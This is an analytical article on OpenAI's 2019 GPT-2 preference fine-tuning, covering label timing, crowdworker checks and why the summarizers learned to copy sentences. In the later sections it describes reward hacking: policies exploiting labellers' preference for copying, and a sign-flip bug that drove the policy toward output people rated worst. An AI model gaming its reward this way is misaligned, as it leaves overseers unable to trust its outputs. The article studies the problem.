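N₀ is the number of labels collected before the policy starts training, N is the total for the run, and Nπ is the number of texts the policy generates, two million. If N is 60,000, as in the largest runs, and N₀ is 10,000, an illustrative figure, then halfway through the run n/Nπ is 0.5 and the square bracket equals 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The system needs 10,000 + 50,000 × 0.75 = 47,500 labels by that point.

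| Texts written | Labels due | Texts per new label at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 20 |
| 500,000 | 31,875 | 27 |
| 1,000,000 | 47,500 | 40 |
| 1,500,000 | 56,875 | 80 |
| 2,000,000 | 60,000 | No new labels |

The labelling rate falls linearly to zero. The Atari schedule uses a different formula but has much the same effect, since both collect about three quarters of the later labels in the first half of the run. One-off collection is the special case N₀ = N.

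If labels fall behind schedule, training pauses until they catch up. This prevents the gaps in labelling that Christiano and colleagues suspected of hurting their Atari results, but the machines may sit idle during these pauses.

To keep labelers supplied, the system sends another batch of requests whenever the total sent is below l(n) + 1,000. By the halfway point of the example, it has sent at least 48,500. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a label typically took about 30 minutes to come back. With exactly 1,000 requests outstanding, about 2,000 labels would arrive each hour, so the 50,000 labels due after the start would take about 25 hours.

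### Twenty reward models in one run

The GPT-2 system trains a reward model before the policy starts training and replaces it 19 times, at evenly spaced label counts, whereas the Atari system constantly updates its reward model. Each replacement starts from the original GPT-2 with a new output layer and trains for a single pass on all the labels collected so far.

If the 19 replacements divide the 50,000 later labels in the example into 20 equal parts, one comes every 2,500 labels. The first comes after about 51,000 texts. Because labelling slows down, the last comes after about 1.55 million texts, and the policy trains against a frozen reward model for the final 22% of the run.

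New labels therefore took effect much more slowly than in Atari, where a judgment could start to change the reward after less than 0.1% of the run. Midway through the GPT-2 example, 1,000 outstanding requests correspond to 40,000 texts, and the wait for the next reward model can add another 100,000 or so. A text might therefore not influence the reward until the policy had trained for another 7% of the run. At the halfway point, the latest 2,500 labels also make up only about 5% of the reward model's training data.

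To track how often the current policy beat the starting model, the system sent labellers sets with two texts from each at a constant rate. The reward model also trained on these labels. Another 5% of requests each went to five different people, so that the researchers could measure agreement between labellers. Because the reported totals count every answer, 60,000 labels cover only about 50,000 different sets of texts.

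### Continuous against one-off collection

For the final evaluation, Ziegler and colleagues took 1,024 prompts per task and had three labelers compare the outputs of two finished policies for each prompt. The policy that the majority preferred won the prompt. The two policies in each row below had the same nominal number of labels.

| Task | Labels for each policy | Continuous wins | One-off wins |
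|---|---|---|---|
| Happy continuation | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Descriptive continuation | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| TL;DR summaries | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

One-off label collection was good enough for style. With 5,000 labels, the policy beat the original GPT-2 on 88% of prompts for happy writing and 86% for descriptive writing.

On the style tasks, Hugging Face's reproduction had nearly the same learning curves as the original code. This is good evidence that the method is repeatable with one-off labels. It doesn't show whether continuous labels would have done better, because OpenAI released only the code for one-off collection.

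In their introduction, Ziegler and colleagues write that labelers preferred the continuous policy 71% of the time on TL;DR summarization, but their table of results gives 64%. They don't explain the difference. It may come from an earlier evaluation, or from a mix-up with another result, since 71% is also how often their main TL;DR policy copied whole sentences. The 64% figure is safer to use because they describe how they measured it.

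### How strong the summarization result is

With 1,024 prompts, the choice of prompts makes the win rate uncertain by about three percentage points either way. The 64% win rate is much further than that from 50%, so labelers did prefer this particular continuous policy's outputs. It is less certain that continuous collection caused the preference, because training the same policy twice can give quite different results. Ziegler and colleagues considered this variation the largest source of uncertainty, but repeating runs with human labels was expensive, and they left error bars off one chart because they had no estimate of it.

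The other comparisons suggest that the noise was large. On TL;DR, the continuous policy with 60,000 labels beat the one with 30,000 on only 40% of prompts. It's hard to see why doubling the labels would make a policy worse, so this is probably noise. On the Bradley–Terry scale, that loss is a gap of 0.41 points, compared with an advantage of 0.58 for continuous over one-off collection. On the news articles, the 60,000-label policy beat the 30,000-label policy on 62% of prompts but lost narrowly to one with 15,000.

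*ROUGE*, an automatic measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one, gives a similarly uneven picture. These are the averages of three versions of the measure:

| Policy | TL;DR | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous, 15,000 labels | 10.1 | 29.6 |
| Continuous, 30,000 labels | 11.0 | 27.0 |
| Continuous, 60,000 labels | 11.2 | 28.7 |
| One-off, 60,000 labels | 11.1 | 25.6 |

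On the news articles, continuous collection leads by about 3 points at 60,000 labels, but Ziegler and colleagues warn that this gap may be "largely noise". The three continuous policies' scores differ by up to 2.6 points and don't rise consistently with the number of labels. Still, all three beat the one-off policy, including the one trained on a quarter as many labels as the one-off policy. On TL;DR, the one-off policy scores about the same as the best continuous policy and higher than the other two.

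Human judges favored continuous collection on both datasets. If the timing of labels made no difference, and each pair of runs was equally likely to come out either way, that would still happen a quarter of the time. The researchers also read the summaries and found that those from the one-off policy were often inaccurate. A real advantage is therefore likely, but its size is unknown. The labelers who judged the summaries came from the same company as those who supplied the training data, so a higher win rate shows a better fit to their taste, which in this project included a preference for copied sentences.

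In later work, Asghari and colleagues likewise describe periodic collection as better than one-off collection, and say the gain grows as the rounds get shorter.

The researchers had expected to need continuous collection, so they gathered even the one-off labels through the same fast-turnaround service. Both policies therefore learned from labels made under similar conditions, which makes the comparison a good test of freshness alone. But one of the main attractions of one-off collection is that labellers can take their time. Slower, more careful labelling might have helped the one-off summarizer close some of the gap, but the experiment did not test this.

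The reproduction doesn't settle the matter either. Hugging Face left summarization out of its published results because training was slow and brittle. One run took almost four days and cost nearly $3,000, on a machine that rented for $31.21 an hour. The reward went up, but the summaries showed signs of overfitting and didn't match the behaviour OpenAI had reported. Exploitation of a frozen reward model would produce these results, but other problems might too. For instance, OpenAI's data had been partly lost or corrupted, and the team had to find substitutes.

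The same team found that a small setting in the optimizer, the routine that updates the network's weights, could change how far a policy moved. With the default version in a newer software library, early updates were much more aggressive, especially for a larger GPT-2. In one run, the KL divergence reached 17.5 against a target of 6. Because such a small setting can affect results this much, a single run of each kind is weak evidence.

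### Why style needed fewer fresh labels

Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the style tasks need very little data. They cite an earlier finding that a model trained only to predict text can learn to classify sentiment from a handful of labelled examples. GPT-2 had presumably already learned to distinguish cheerful from gloomy prose, so the reward model only had to learn which people wanted. Labels on the starting model's texts are enough for that, and what counts as cheerful doesn't change much as the policy gets more cheerful.

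The results with larger datasets fit this explanation. One-off policies trained on 20,000 labels beat those trained on 5,000 on only 52% of prompts for happy writing and 53% for descriptive writing. If four times as many labels make so little difference, fresher labels can't help much either. The task was too easy to show a benefit, so the 50–50 result is weak evidence about fresh labels in general.

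The evaluation may also have been too coarse. In another experiment, with a smaller GPT-2, Ziegler and colleagues replaced the labelers with a program that rated how positive a text was. The policy needed 20,000 to 60,000 of the program's choices to score nearly as well as one trained directly on the program's ratings, far more than the 5,000 human labels that seemed enough for happy writing. A precise score can reveal differences that people would miss when choosing between two already cheerful texts.

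Summarization is harder for the reward model because it has to check up to 75 tokens against a source of up to 500, and the starting model produces few good examples to learn from. When the researchers checked 30 of the starting model's summaries from each dataset, only six in each set were accurate. If each summary independently has a 20% chance of being accurate, 41% of four-way comparisons contain no accurate summary and only 18% contain two or more. From labels on these samples, the reward model can learn something about avoiding the worst errors, but little about what separates a good accurate summary from a poor one. An improved policy produces many more comparisons between accurate summaries. The one-off policy's inaccurate summaries are what one would expect if its reward model had been trained on too few such comparisons.

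Training also changed the summarizers a lot. OpenAI reported that 91.7% of sentences in the original GPT-2's summaries of news articles did not appear in the source. After training, the figure was 2.5%, because the policy had learned to copy. On TL;DR, it fell from 96.3% to 29.0%. A reward model trained only on the original model's summaries would have had few comparisons between mostly copied summaries to learn from.

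The KL penalty probably explains part of the difference too. A commenter on nostalgebraist's blog post *on learning to summarize* argued that the lack of such a penalty in 2017 was enough to explain why one-off labels had failed in Atari. The commenter also guessed that larger models on realistic tasks learn rewards that generalize better. The style results fit both ideas. But a penalty was not enough in the summarization runs, where one-off labels still did worse.

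The penalty on the summarizers may have been too weak. The controller kept the style policies near a chosen distance from the original model, but the summarizers had a fixed β and could move as far as the reward justified. Holding a one-off summarizer to a similar target would have helped separate the effect of the looser penalty from the difficulty of the task.

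## Why continuous collection was hard to run

Ziegler and colleagues got their best summaries from continuous collection but decided to give it up because the software was complicated, faults were hard to trace, and there was too little time to check the labels properly. They believed that label quality was the main limit on their results, and that collecting labels during training had lowered it.

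### Three programs in one loop

A continuous run gathers labels, trains reward models and trains the policy at the same time. Policy training can't continue without enough labels, labelers need samples from the policy, and each new reward model needs the latest labels, so a bug in any of the three jobs broke the whole run. Suppose each job has a 10% chance of failing on any given day. A three-day run would then finish without a failure only 39% of the time (0.9⁹). When the jobs run separately, a failure affects only the stage where it happens.

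A fault in one part of the loop also spreads to the others. If the summaries get worse halfway through a run, the policy may be learning too fast, the reward model may have overfitted, or the labelers may be rushing. Any of these produces worse summaries, which are then labelled and used to train the next reward model, so all three parts show problems by the time anyone investigates.

Ziegler and colleagues could often find a fault only by keeping two parts of the system fixed and testing the third, for example by training a reward model on its own with the labels they already had. They then switched back to the continuous system until the next problem. But a reward model can work well on saved labels and still fail when a changing policy supplies the texts. Rerunning the full loop after a fix also produces different texts, which need new labels from people.

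In their continuous runs, Asghari and colleagues avoided the problem of label quality, because their simulated labelers needed no checking.

### Checking workers in half an hour

The labels came from Scale AI, which hires people to label data. Companies rarely describe this kind of work in detail. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Scale AI's *How to Label 1M Data Points/Week* (2019) is useful because it does describe the work in detail, though it is the company's account of its own product.

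On most projects, Scale sent each task to several people, who either answered independently or checked each other's work. It also held back finished batches while it learned more about the workers, and had doubtful answers redone. This process took days, but OpenAI wanted about 5,000 labels an hour, each in under 30 minutes, so Scale had to return each label after only one person had seen the task.

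That left *benchmark questions*, whose answers the company already knew. The system worked as follows:

1. A few trusted labelers learned the task from written instructions and about 100 comparisons that the researchers had answered.
2. Several of them answered the same questions about the starting model's texts. If nearly all chose the same text, the question became a benchmark.
3. Once there were enough benchmarks, freelancers could join. They saw benchmarks mixed in with real questions.
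4. The system estimated each worker's reliability from the benchmark answers and removed those who did badly.

The benchmarks had to be clear-cut because it is hard to tell from ordinary questions whether a worker is trying. On the happy-writing task, two labelers chose the same text 38% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. If an honest worker also matches a reference answer 38% of the time, it takes about 135 questions to distinguish that worker from a guesser, with a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other. If the honest worker gets 90% of the benchmarks right, six benchmarks are enough.

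If one question in ten is a benchmark, a labeller who guesses has answered 54 real questions by the time the sixth benchmark comes up. In a continuous system, those 54 labels may already have helped train a reward model. Deleting them keeps them out of the next reward model, which is trained from scratch, but doesn't undo what the policy learned from the previous one. That policy also generates the texts that everyone labels next.

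When Scale AI served workers a fixed share of benchmarks, its system took a long time to detect that a good worker was having a bad day. Scale AI shortened this delay by serving more benchmarks as soon as a worker's quality seemed to dip.

In the descriptive-writing task, the most descriptive of the four texts was usually also the longest, so a worker could pass the benchmarks by always picking the longest one, and earn more by working faster. Scale noticed the problem when an audit showed falling quality and workers were spending less time on each question. It then added benchmarks in which the longest text was the wrong answer.

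Scale also had workers relabel a sample of the researchers' own comparisons every day, and its software raised an alert if quality fell. Scale says this monitoring caught some problems quickly, but Ziegler and colleagues recall that they often learned of a drop in quality only after a run had finished, sometimes well after. Both accounts can be true, because workers supplying 5,000 labels an hour could produce all 60,000 labels for a summarizer in 12 hours, between one daily check and the next.

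Vetting workers also added work. Workers answered benchmark questions that were not used for training, and the project threw away the labels of people who failed. For a short run, vetting could easily take more work than the labelling itself, unless the same good workers stayed on for several tasks. Scale also gave its workers practice tasks to keep them "warmed up" while they waited for OpenAI to send more.

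### Benchmarks from an outdated model

The benchmark questions used texts written by the starting model. The real questions did too at the beginning of a run, so nobody could tell the two apart. As training changed the policy, the texts in the real questions changed as well, which made it possible to recognise the benchmarks.

A worker could now learn to recognise a benchmark, because its four ordinary continuations stand out after a few hours of consistently cheerful ones. Someone who wanted to save effort could then answer the benchmarks carefully and guess the rest, and the reliability estimate would stay high.

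Honest workers are also harder to assess, because the questions get harder as training goes on. Early on, a worker may have to pick the one happy text out of four when the other three are gloomy or neutral, and trusted labelers tend to agree on the answer. Later, all four may be happy and the worker has to judge which is happiest, so a good record on the early questions is weak evidence of skill at the later ones.

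Scale acknowledged that questions with a consensus answer are clearer than average, so its benchmarks weren't representative even at the start. It accepted this because it mainly wanted to remove cheats and unqualified workers while leaving room for differences in taste. That is reasonable for a fixed set of texts, but in a continuous run the benchmarks become less and less representative.

Later evidence supports the concern about recognisable benchmarks. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that benchmarks should have answers that are certain and should look like the rest of the work. They tested two kinds of check on 90 online workers. One was an ordinary-looking comparison with a clear answer, and the other contained an instruction, such as to select the first option. For each kind, they compared workers who passed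 every check with those who failed at least one. The two groups differed more in their accuracy on the other questions when the checks were ordinary-looking. The experiment didn't involve a changing policy, but it suggests that Scale's checks lost some of their value as they became easier to spot.

Adding more benchmarks would help only slowly. In a mathematical model by Liu and colleagues, workers put in just enough effort to earn a bonus for passing. The employer loses something by not seeing everyone's effort directly, and this loss shrinks roughly as 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of benchmark checks. Going from 25 checks to 100 divides the loss by about 2.4.

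A better fix is to make new benchmarks from the current policy's texts. Liu and colleagues propose using a reward model to find the comparisons with the clearest answers, with human experts filtering them if needed. In a continuous run, this would be partly circular, because the workers being tested supplied the labels that trained the reward model. Having trusted people label the new comparisons avoids this problem, but it takes time, and the policy keeps changing while they work.

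### Why scores out of ten drifted

Scores in the early version of the system drifted because people judge things partly against what they have recently seen. A summary that seems good after bad ones can seem mediocre after better ones.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) measured a similar effect in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal by a short route that avoided certain squares. After each step, people moved a slider between punishment and praise, and the researchers recorded its position as a number from −50 to 50. The dog's behaviour was scripted to be bad, passable or good in the first two attempts, and always passable in the third.

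The first step of the third attempt was the same for everyone. On average, people who had watched a bad dog praised it (+9.8), while those who had watched a passable dog (−18.3) or a good one (−10.8) punished it. The last two averages did not differ significantly, but both differed from the first. These people were trying to teach, so some may have used praise deliberately to encourage improvement. Labelers scoring a text have no such reason, but they can still lose track of their old standard.

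Drift in labelers' standards is a serious problem for a reward model. Suppose labelers give a typical early summary a 5. By the end of the run, the summaries are much better, but labelers have got used to them and still give a typical one a 5. A reward model trained on all these scores learns to rate typical early and late summaries the same, despite the improvement. The drift also spoils benchmarks, because a careful worker with stricter standards no longer matches the scores that trusted labelers gave at the start.

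Comparisons avoid most of the problems caused by labelers changing their standards. If a labeler becomes two points stricter, all four texts lose two points and the same one is still the best. Labelers couldn't show whether a policy had improved by comparing four of its own texts, but they could with the sets that contained two texts from the starting model and two from the current policy.

### How often people agreed

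After collecting the data, Ziegler and colleagues checked its quality on two tasks. They took 100 questions that five labelers had already answered, and two of the researchers answered each one. The table shows how often two people picked the same text out of four, with the margin of error in percentage points.

| Pair | Happy continuation | TL;DR summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two random choices | 25% | 25% |
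| Two labelers | 38% ± 2 | 46% ± 2 |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44% ± 5 | 38% ± 5 |
| Two researchers | 62% ± 5 | 61% ± 5 |

The main text of their paper gives 38% and 46% as the researchers' agreement with the labelers. In their table, those figures are for agreement between pairs of labelers, so the text probably quotes the wrong row.

The two tasks show different patterns. If a labeler either judged as a researcher would or picked at random, the expected agreement between researchers and labelers on happy writing, calculated from the other two rows, would be about 47%. This is close to the measured 44%, so the labelers' errors on that task look like ordinary carelessness or noise.

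For summaries, the same calculation gives about 53%, but the measured figure is 38%. The labelers agreed with each other more often than with the researchers, so random errors don't explain the gap. They had probably settled on a standard of their own, though 100 questions are too few to be sure. A shared standard would do more harm than random errors, which tend to cancel out over thousands of labels, because the reward model would learn it.

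This kind of error is also hard to catch with benchmarks. If the trusted labelers share the preference, the benchmark answers will reflect it, and a worker whose judgments match the researchers' may look unreliable.

All 100 questions used texts written by the starting model, so the figures describe the labels under the conditions where Scale's checks worked best. Nobody published a similar measurement for texts from late in training.

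Some of the disagreement came from the task. A labeler might have to choose between an accurate summary that misses the point and a complete one that contains a mistake. Even the researchers disagreed on almost four questions in ten. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking people to describe a summary's problems or propose a correction. Two people who disagree about which problem is worst may still agree that each has found a real one, which makes it easier to tell who is paying attention.

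### A run with the reward reversed

One failure came from the code, not the labels. The policy should have maximised the reward minus the KL penalty, r − β log(π/ρ).

A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. Normally, such a mistake gives −r + β log(π/ρ), which encourages the policy to move away from ordinary language, and it ends up writing gibberish. But the same bug also reversed the KL penalty, so the policy was in effect maximising this:

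−r − β log(π/ρ)

The penalty still kept the text fluent, but training pushed the policy toward whatever people would rate worst. The instructions for happy writing required labelers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent.

OpenAI never published the details. In *The True Story of How GPT-2 Became Maximally Lewd*, a video script, Jai and Writer guess that the code used the same inverted variable in both the penalty and the total. The penalty would then have been flipped twice, leaving it the right way round.

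The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. Continuous labelling alone doesn't explain the failure. The error was in how the code used the scores, so a policy trained overnight against a frozen reward model could have gone wrong in the same way. Labels could not have corrected the error either, because as the reward model got better at recognising what people disliked, the policy could produce it more accurately.

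In a continuous system, people see the policy's texts during the run and could raise the alarm, but Ziegler and colleagues' labelers had no way to stop the training. They mention Toyota's Andon cord, which factory workers pull to stop the production line. A similar mechanism would have let any labeler stop the training.

### The proposal to use batches

Ziegler and colleagues proposed batched collection as a compromise. Labelers would judge the starting model's texts in the first round and the newly trained policy's texts in each later round. The researchers would then retrain the reward model from scratch on all the labels so far and freeze it before training the policy again.

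The main gain from batching is time. If labels can take days, the company can again ask several people the same question, hold answers until it knows who gave them, and have doubtful ones redone. It can remove bad labels before they affect any model. Trusted labelers could also make new benchmarks for each round from the outputs of the same policy that generated the real questions.

Collecting labels in batches also makes the software simpler. Each stage starts from a finished dataset and produces something the researchers can inspect. They can train ten versions of the reward model on the same labels and pick the best one before using it to train the policy. Human labels are expensive, so the datasets are small and retraining the reward model from scratch takes little compute.

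Batches also leave time to choose which texts people should label. The reward model learns from a fixed set of answers, like any classifier, so researchers can use existing methods for picking informative examples in bulk. Some methods pick examples the model is unsure about, and others pick examples that differ from those already labelled. Ziegler and colleagues listed these as options but didn't test them. They may not help much, since picking the clips that the reward models disagreed on gave little or no benefit in the Atari experiments.

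Collecting labels in batches allows more distribution shift within each round, the problem that continuous collection was meant to solve. In 2019, researchers could only guess whether better labels would make up for being more out of date. None of the GPT-2 runs used slow, carefully checked labels or more than one large round.

### An earlier test on a question-answering bot

The proposal did have some experimental support. Ziegler and colleagues cite *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop*, by Li, Miller and colleagues at Facebook (2016). The bot in that paper answered questions about short stories or films by choosing from a list of answers, and a simulated teacher replied. In the main task, the bot got a reward for only half of its correct answers, along with a comment such as "Yes, that's right!"

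Li and colleagues varied how many answers the bot gave before each update and found that this made little difference to its final accuracy. In the extreme case, the bot answered a whole dataset of questions, trained on the feedback until it stopped improving, and then answered a new set. When it learned by imitating its rewarded answers, its accuracy on the stories rose from 74% after the first round to 98% after the sixth.

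When the bot learned only by predicting the teacher's comments, large rounds made its accuracy unstable. Over six rounds it was 99%, 96%, 100%, 30%, 100% and 29%. Once the bot was nearly always right, almost every comment was praise, and it learned to predict the same comment whatever the question. Its answers then got worse, which produced more varied comments, and it recovered until the next collapse. Training equally on each kind of comment, including comments from earlier rounds, kept accuracy at 97% or above. Having the bot answer at random half the time also worked, but a quarter of the time wasn't enough.

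A reward model trained on comparisons is less prone to this failure, because every comparison has a winner and at least one loser. The plan to keep all the old labels should also help. Still, the result shows that a scheme can work for three rounds and fail in the fourth.

The study supports the 2019 proposal less than it appears to. The bot learned directly from the teacher's rewards and comments, so it had no frozen reward model to exploit. Its answers were also either right or wrong, whereas a summary can go wrong in ways that nobody has labelled yet.

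Li and colleagues collected feedback from real people in a single batch, because a fixed bot can answer thousands of questions without anyone having to synchronize many copies of a changing model. They first trained the bot on 1,000 questions, then gathered written feedback on 10,000 of its answers. Learning from both the written feedback and the rewards raised its accuracy from 33% to 44%. They did not test continuous collection with people for comparison.

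## How the summarizers learned to copy

After training on 60,000 labels, the continuous summarizers copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on TL;DR and 98% of the time on CNN/Daily Mail. Other researchers had built copying mechanisms into their summarization models, but GPT-2 had none, so the copying came from the training.

The labelers preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. OpenAI reported that its own researchers disagreed and found the human-written summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message.

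### What the policies copied

One of the Reddit texts comes from an argument about an election recount. The writer argues that nobody knows yet what went wrong with the voting machines, so nobody can say which candidate the problem helped. The writer imagines, for example, a machine that shows 120 votes when officials reported 100, because 20 ballots had to be scanned again.

The writer's own summary gives the main point in one sentence. The original GPT-2 invented a story about officials who failed to count ballots by hand in time. The trained policy copied the description of the imaginary machine, dropped the "e.g." that marked it as an example, and broke off mid-sentence. Nearly every word of the policy's summary is in the source, but a reader would take the example for fact and miss the main point.

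The policy copied selectively. It began its summary with the first three words of the source for 28% of Reddit posts and 78% of news articles. The rate was only 0.2% for posts that opened with a greeting or filler such as "hey" or "okay", and 1.4% for news articles with a colon in the first three words, usually after a label such as "Winner:".

The original GPT-2 also skipped such openings, so skipping them may not show good judgment. On the news articles, GPT-2 copied the first three words 10% of the time overall, but only 1% of the time when they contained a colon. A policy rewarded for copying anything at all could have kept this habit and copied from further down. Ziegler and colleagues say they can't show that the reward model learned anything smarter than to reward copying.

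The next table compares the copying policy with the original GPT-2 and with two policies that had *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate human-written examples. The researchers judged accuracy themselves on 30 summaries per dataset. They counted a summary as accurate if the source supported everything in it.

| Summaries from | Sentences copied, TL;DR | Sentences copied, CNN/Daily Mail | Accurate, TL;DR | Accurate, CNN/Daily Mail |
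|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| GPT-2 after human feedback | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Supervised GPT-2 | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Supervised GPT-2 after human feedback | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| People | 1% | 3% | Not checked | Not checked |

Thirty summaries is a small sample, but the difference between 6 and 26 is too large to be due to chance. The paper's text rounds the copying policy's accuracy to 90% and 95%, but the counts give 87% and 97%.

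### Labelers preferred the first three sentences

Ziegler and colleagues also tested *lead-3*, a baseline that copies the first three sentences of the source. Labelers slightly preferred it to the trained policy.

| Opponent | Copying policy wins, TL;DR | Copying policy wins, CNN/Daily Mail | Lead-3 wins, TL;DR | Lead-3 wins, CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 96% | 91% | Not tested | Not tested |
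| Supervised GPT-2 | 97% | 80% | 97% | 89% |
| Supervised GPT-2 after human feedback | 80% | 74% | 75% | 85% |
| Human-written summaries | 96% | 84% | 97% | 89% |
| Lead-3 | 45% | 40% | – | – |

After training on 60,000 labels and two million practice summaries, the policy had learned most of what labelers rewarded, but they still judged its summaries slightly worse than those of lead-3, a simple rule that copies an article's first three sentences.

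### How occasional copying became a habit

Copying could take over without anyone asking for it:

1. The original GPT-2 sometimes copies. If each summary has three sentences and each sentence is copied independently, about two thirds of the four-way comparisons on news articles contain at least one copied sentence, and about a third of those on Reddit posts.
2. A copied sentence is usually true, while GPT-2's own sentences often aren't.
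3. Labelers pick the accurate summary. Their instructions described a summary as bad if it included information missing from the source, or, for news, quotations that weren't verbatim. Nothing in the instructions discouraged copying.
4. The reward model learns to score copied text higher. It is probably easier for a network to detect that a phrase appears in the source than to check whether a paraphrase is true.
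5. Policy training makes high-scoring texts more likely, so the policy copies more.
6. In a continuous run, the next labels are for this policy's summaries. As copying spreads, labelers see fewer summaries in new words, and a good one rarely gets the chance to win.

It doesn't take much extra reward to produce this result. Suppose, as a simplification, that each summary is either copied or original and that copying adds a fixed amount to the score. By the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, that amount is β times the logarithm of the change in the odds:

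bonus = β × log[(odds of copying after training) / (odds before)]

For the news articles, copying rose from 8.3% to 97.5%, which multiplies the odds by about 430. With β at 0.1, the bonus is 0.61 points, or 0.61 standard deviations of the original GPT-2's scores. For TL;DR, copying rose from 3.7% to 71%, and with β at 0.03 the bonus is only 0.12 points. These estimates are rough because the published percentages count sentences, not summaries. Still, a mild preference for copying among labelers would have been enough to produce these increases, and their actual preference was stronger.

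Labels from the progress checks also trained the reward model, which may have strengthened the tendency to copy. Late in a run, these checks usually compared the current policy's copied sentences with summaries by the original GPT-2, most of which were inaccurate.

### Copying as the easiest way to be accurate

The simplest explanation for the labelers' choices is that copied summaries were better than the alternatives they saw during training. The supervised models, for example, often swapped names or merged several sentences into a false one. A careful judge would prefer a dull but accurate summary to a fluent one with errors like these.

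The 2020 project provides some evidence that careful judges did favor summaries that copied more. Stiennon and colleagues took pairs of Reddit summaries by a small supervised model and measured which shared more wording with the post. Researchers chose the one that copied more 62% of the time, and labelers 58%. When the pairs came from the project's best policy after human feedback, labelers chose the one that copied more only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Copying seems to matter less to people once a model can paraphrase reliably, though the two sets of summaries also differed in other ways.

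If the human-written summaries were also accurate, as the researchers believed, a preference for accuracy doesn't so easily explain why labelers chose the copied summaries over them 96% of the time.

### Copying as a shortcut for labelers

OpenAI attributed the copying to labelers who wanted to work fast and followed the rule "if the summary copies, then select it." A labeler can check in seconds whether a sentence appears in an article, but checking a paraphrase requires reading and understanding the relevant passage. Labelers agreed with each other more than with the researchers, which is consistent with a shared shortcut.

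It also fits labelers sincerely sharing a preference. Nobody reported watching them work or asking for their reasons, and the rule can't fully explain their choices. On news articles, lead-3 and the policy both copied almost all of their text, yet labelers preferred lead-3 on 60% of the articles. They must have been responding to which sentences were copied, or to how well those sentences read together. News writers usually put the main facts first, which gives lead-3 an advantage.

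A labeler who always picked the summary with the most copying would probably have passed Scale AI's quality checks. The benchmark questions used summaries from the original GPT-2, and a copied summary was often the only accurate choice.

The human-written Reddit summaries were also a weak standard of comparison. Reddit users write them for their own posts, often as a joke. In one published example, the writer of a long, heartfelt post about a musician summed it up in seven words of deliberately broken English. The trained policy copied four sentences from near the top, including the main point that the music moves the writer, so a labeller could prefer the copy without taking a shortcut.

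Stiennon and colleagues later changed both the labelers and the Reddit data. They paid labelers by the hour, trained them on the task, and removed human-written summaries shorter than 24 tokens or longer than 48. In their evaluations, simple copying baselines did poorly on Reddit posts, whereas lead-3 had a 97% win rate in 2019. Better labelers probably explain part of the change, but better human-written summaries would also have made the baselines do worse.

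The reversal was also only partial. The reward models trained on the new labels scored the human-written summary higher than lead-3 only 63% of the time for the smaller model and 56% for the larger one.

### A second look at the news summaries

Like the earlier labelers, the new ones rated lead-3 above the human-written summaries on news articles, giving it an average of 6.23 out of 7 compared with 5.54. Part of the gap came from length, since lead-3 was about 50% longer and could cover more. But Stiennon and colleagues estimated that lead-3 would still score slightly higher, at 5.68, if it were the same length as the human-written summaries.

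This worried the researchers enough to go through a sample of 143 comparisons. In 20 of them, a labeler had rated lead-3 at least three points higher. A similar margin in the other direction appeared only seven times. They read the labelers' explanations for the 20 cases and mostly agreed with them:

- In 13 cases, the human-written summary left out a key point of the article.
- In 10 cases, it contained information that wasn't in the article.

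At least three summaries had both faults, probably because of how the dataset was made. Its "summaries" are the highlights that news sites printed with their articles, often written for someone who had already read the headline. The dataset doesn't include the headlines, so a labeler who saw only the article and the highlights would find some highlights incomplete and others invented.

Excluding the 20 cases would close about half a point of the 0.69-point gap between lead-3 and the human-written summaries. That overstates their effect a little, because excluding only lead-3's biggest wins would narrow any gap. The researchers didn't report checking the many smaller preferences in the same way. But the result undercuts OpenAI's 2019 view of the news labels, because at least some of what had looked like labelers taking a shortcut was a fair reaction to flawed reference summaries.

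If three copied sentences can beat the highlights, then beating the highlights is poor evidence that the copying policy, or any other model, can summarize. This is partly why the 2020 project trained on Reddit posts, where copying the opening works less well.

### The missing supervised start

The main policies started from a GPT-2 that had never trained on human-written summaries. Ziegler and colleagues also ran the same feedback training from a supervised model. The copying then nearly disappeared on Reddit posts, where the final policy copied 6% of its sentences. On news articles, it copied 30%.

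The labels still rewarded copying, and training on them roughly doubled the supervised model's copying on both datasets, from 3% to 6% on one and from 16% to 30% on the other, though the policy didn't move nearly as far toward copying.

Why it stopped there is unclear. On news articles, the supervised model copied twice as often as the original GPT-2, so training had more copying to reinforce. 19 of its 30 summaries were also accurate, which left less to gain from copying. But on Reddit posts only 8 of 30 were accurate, hardly better than the original, and copying stayed even lower.

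The KL penalty may be part of the reason, though Ziegler and colleagues did not test this. In these runs, the penalty was based on distance from the supervised model. A model that copies an occasional sentence may still give a very low probability to a summary copied from start to finish, and the penalty would then greatly reduce the reward for such summaries.

The summaries that copied less were also less accurate. After feedback, the supervised policy produced 11 accurate summaries out of 30 on Reddit posts, compared with 26 for the copying policy. It had the best average ROUGE score of all the 2019 policies on both datasets, but labelers had good reason to prefer the more accurate copying policy, which they chose over it 80% of the time on Reddit posts and 74% on news articles.

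These runs make it harder to credit batching for the drop in copying in 2020. Stiennon and colleagues also started from supervised models, and on Reddit posts a supervised start had already cut copying to 6% in 2019 under the old collection scheme. In the 2020 project, the share of a summary's word pairs that appeared in the same order in the post fell from 49% to 46% after feedback for the larger policy and rose from 49% to 53% for the smaller one. Feedback no longer increased copying much, but the labelers and the size of the models had changed along with the timing of collection.

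### How much of the failure was due to timing

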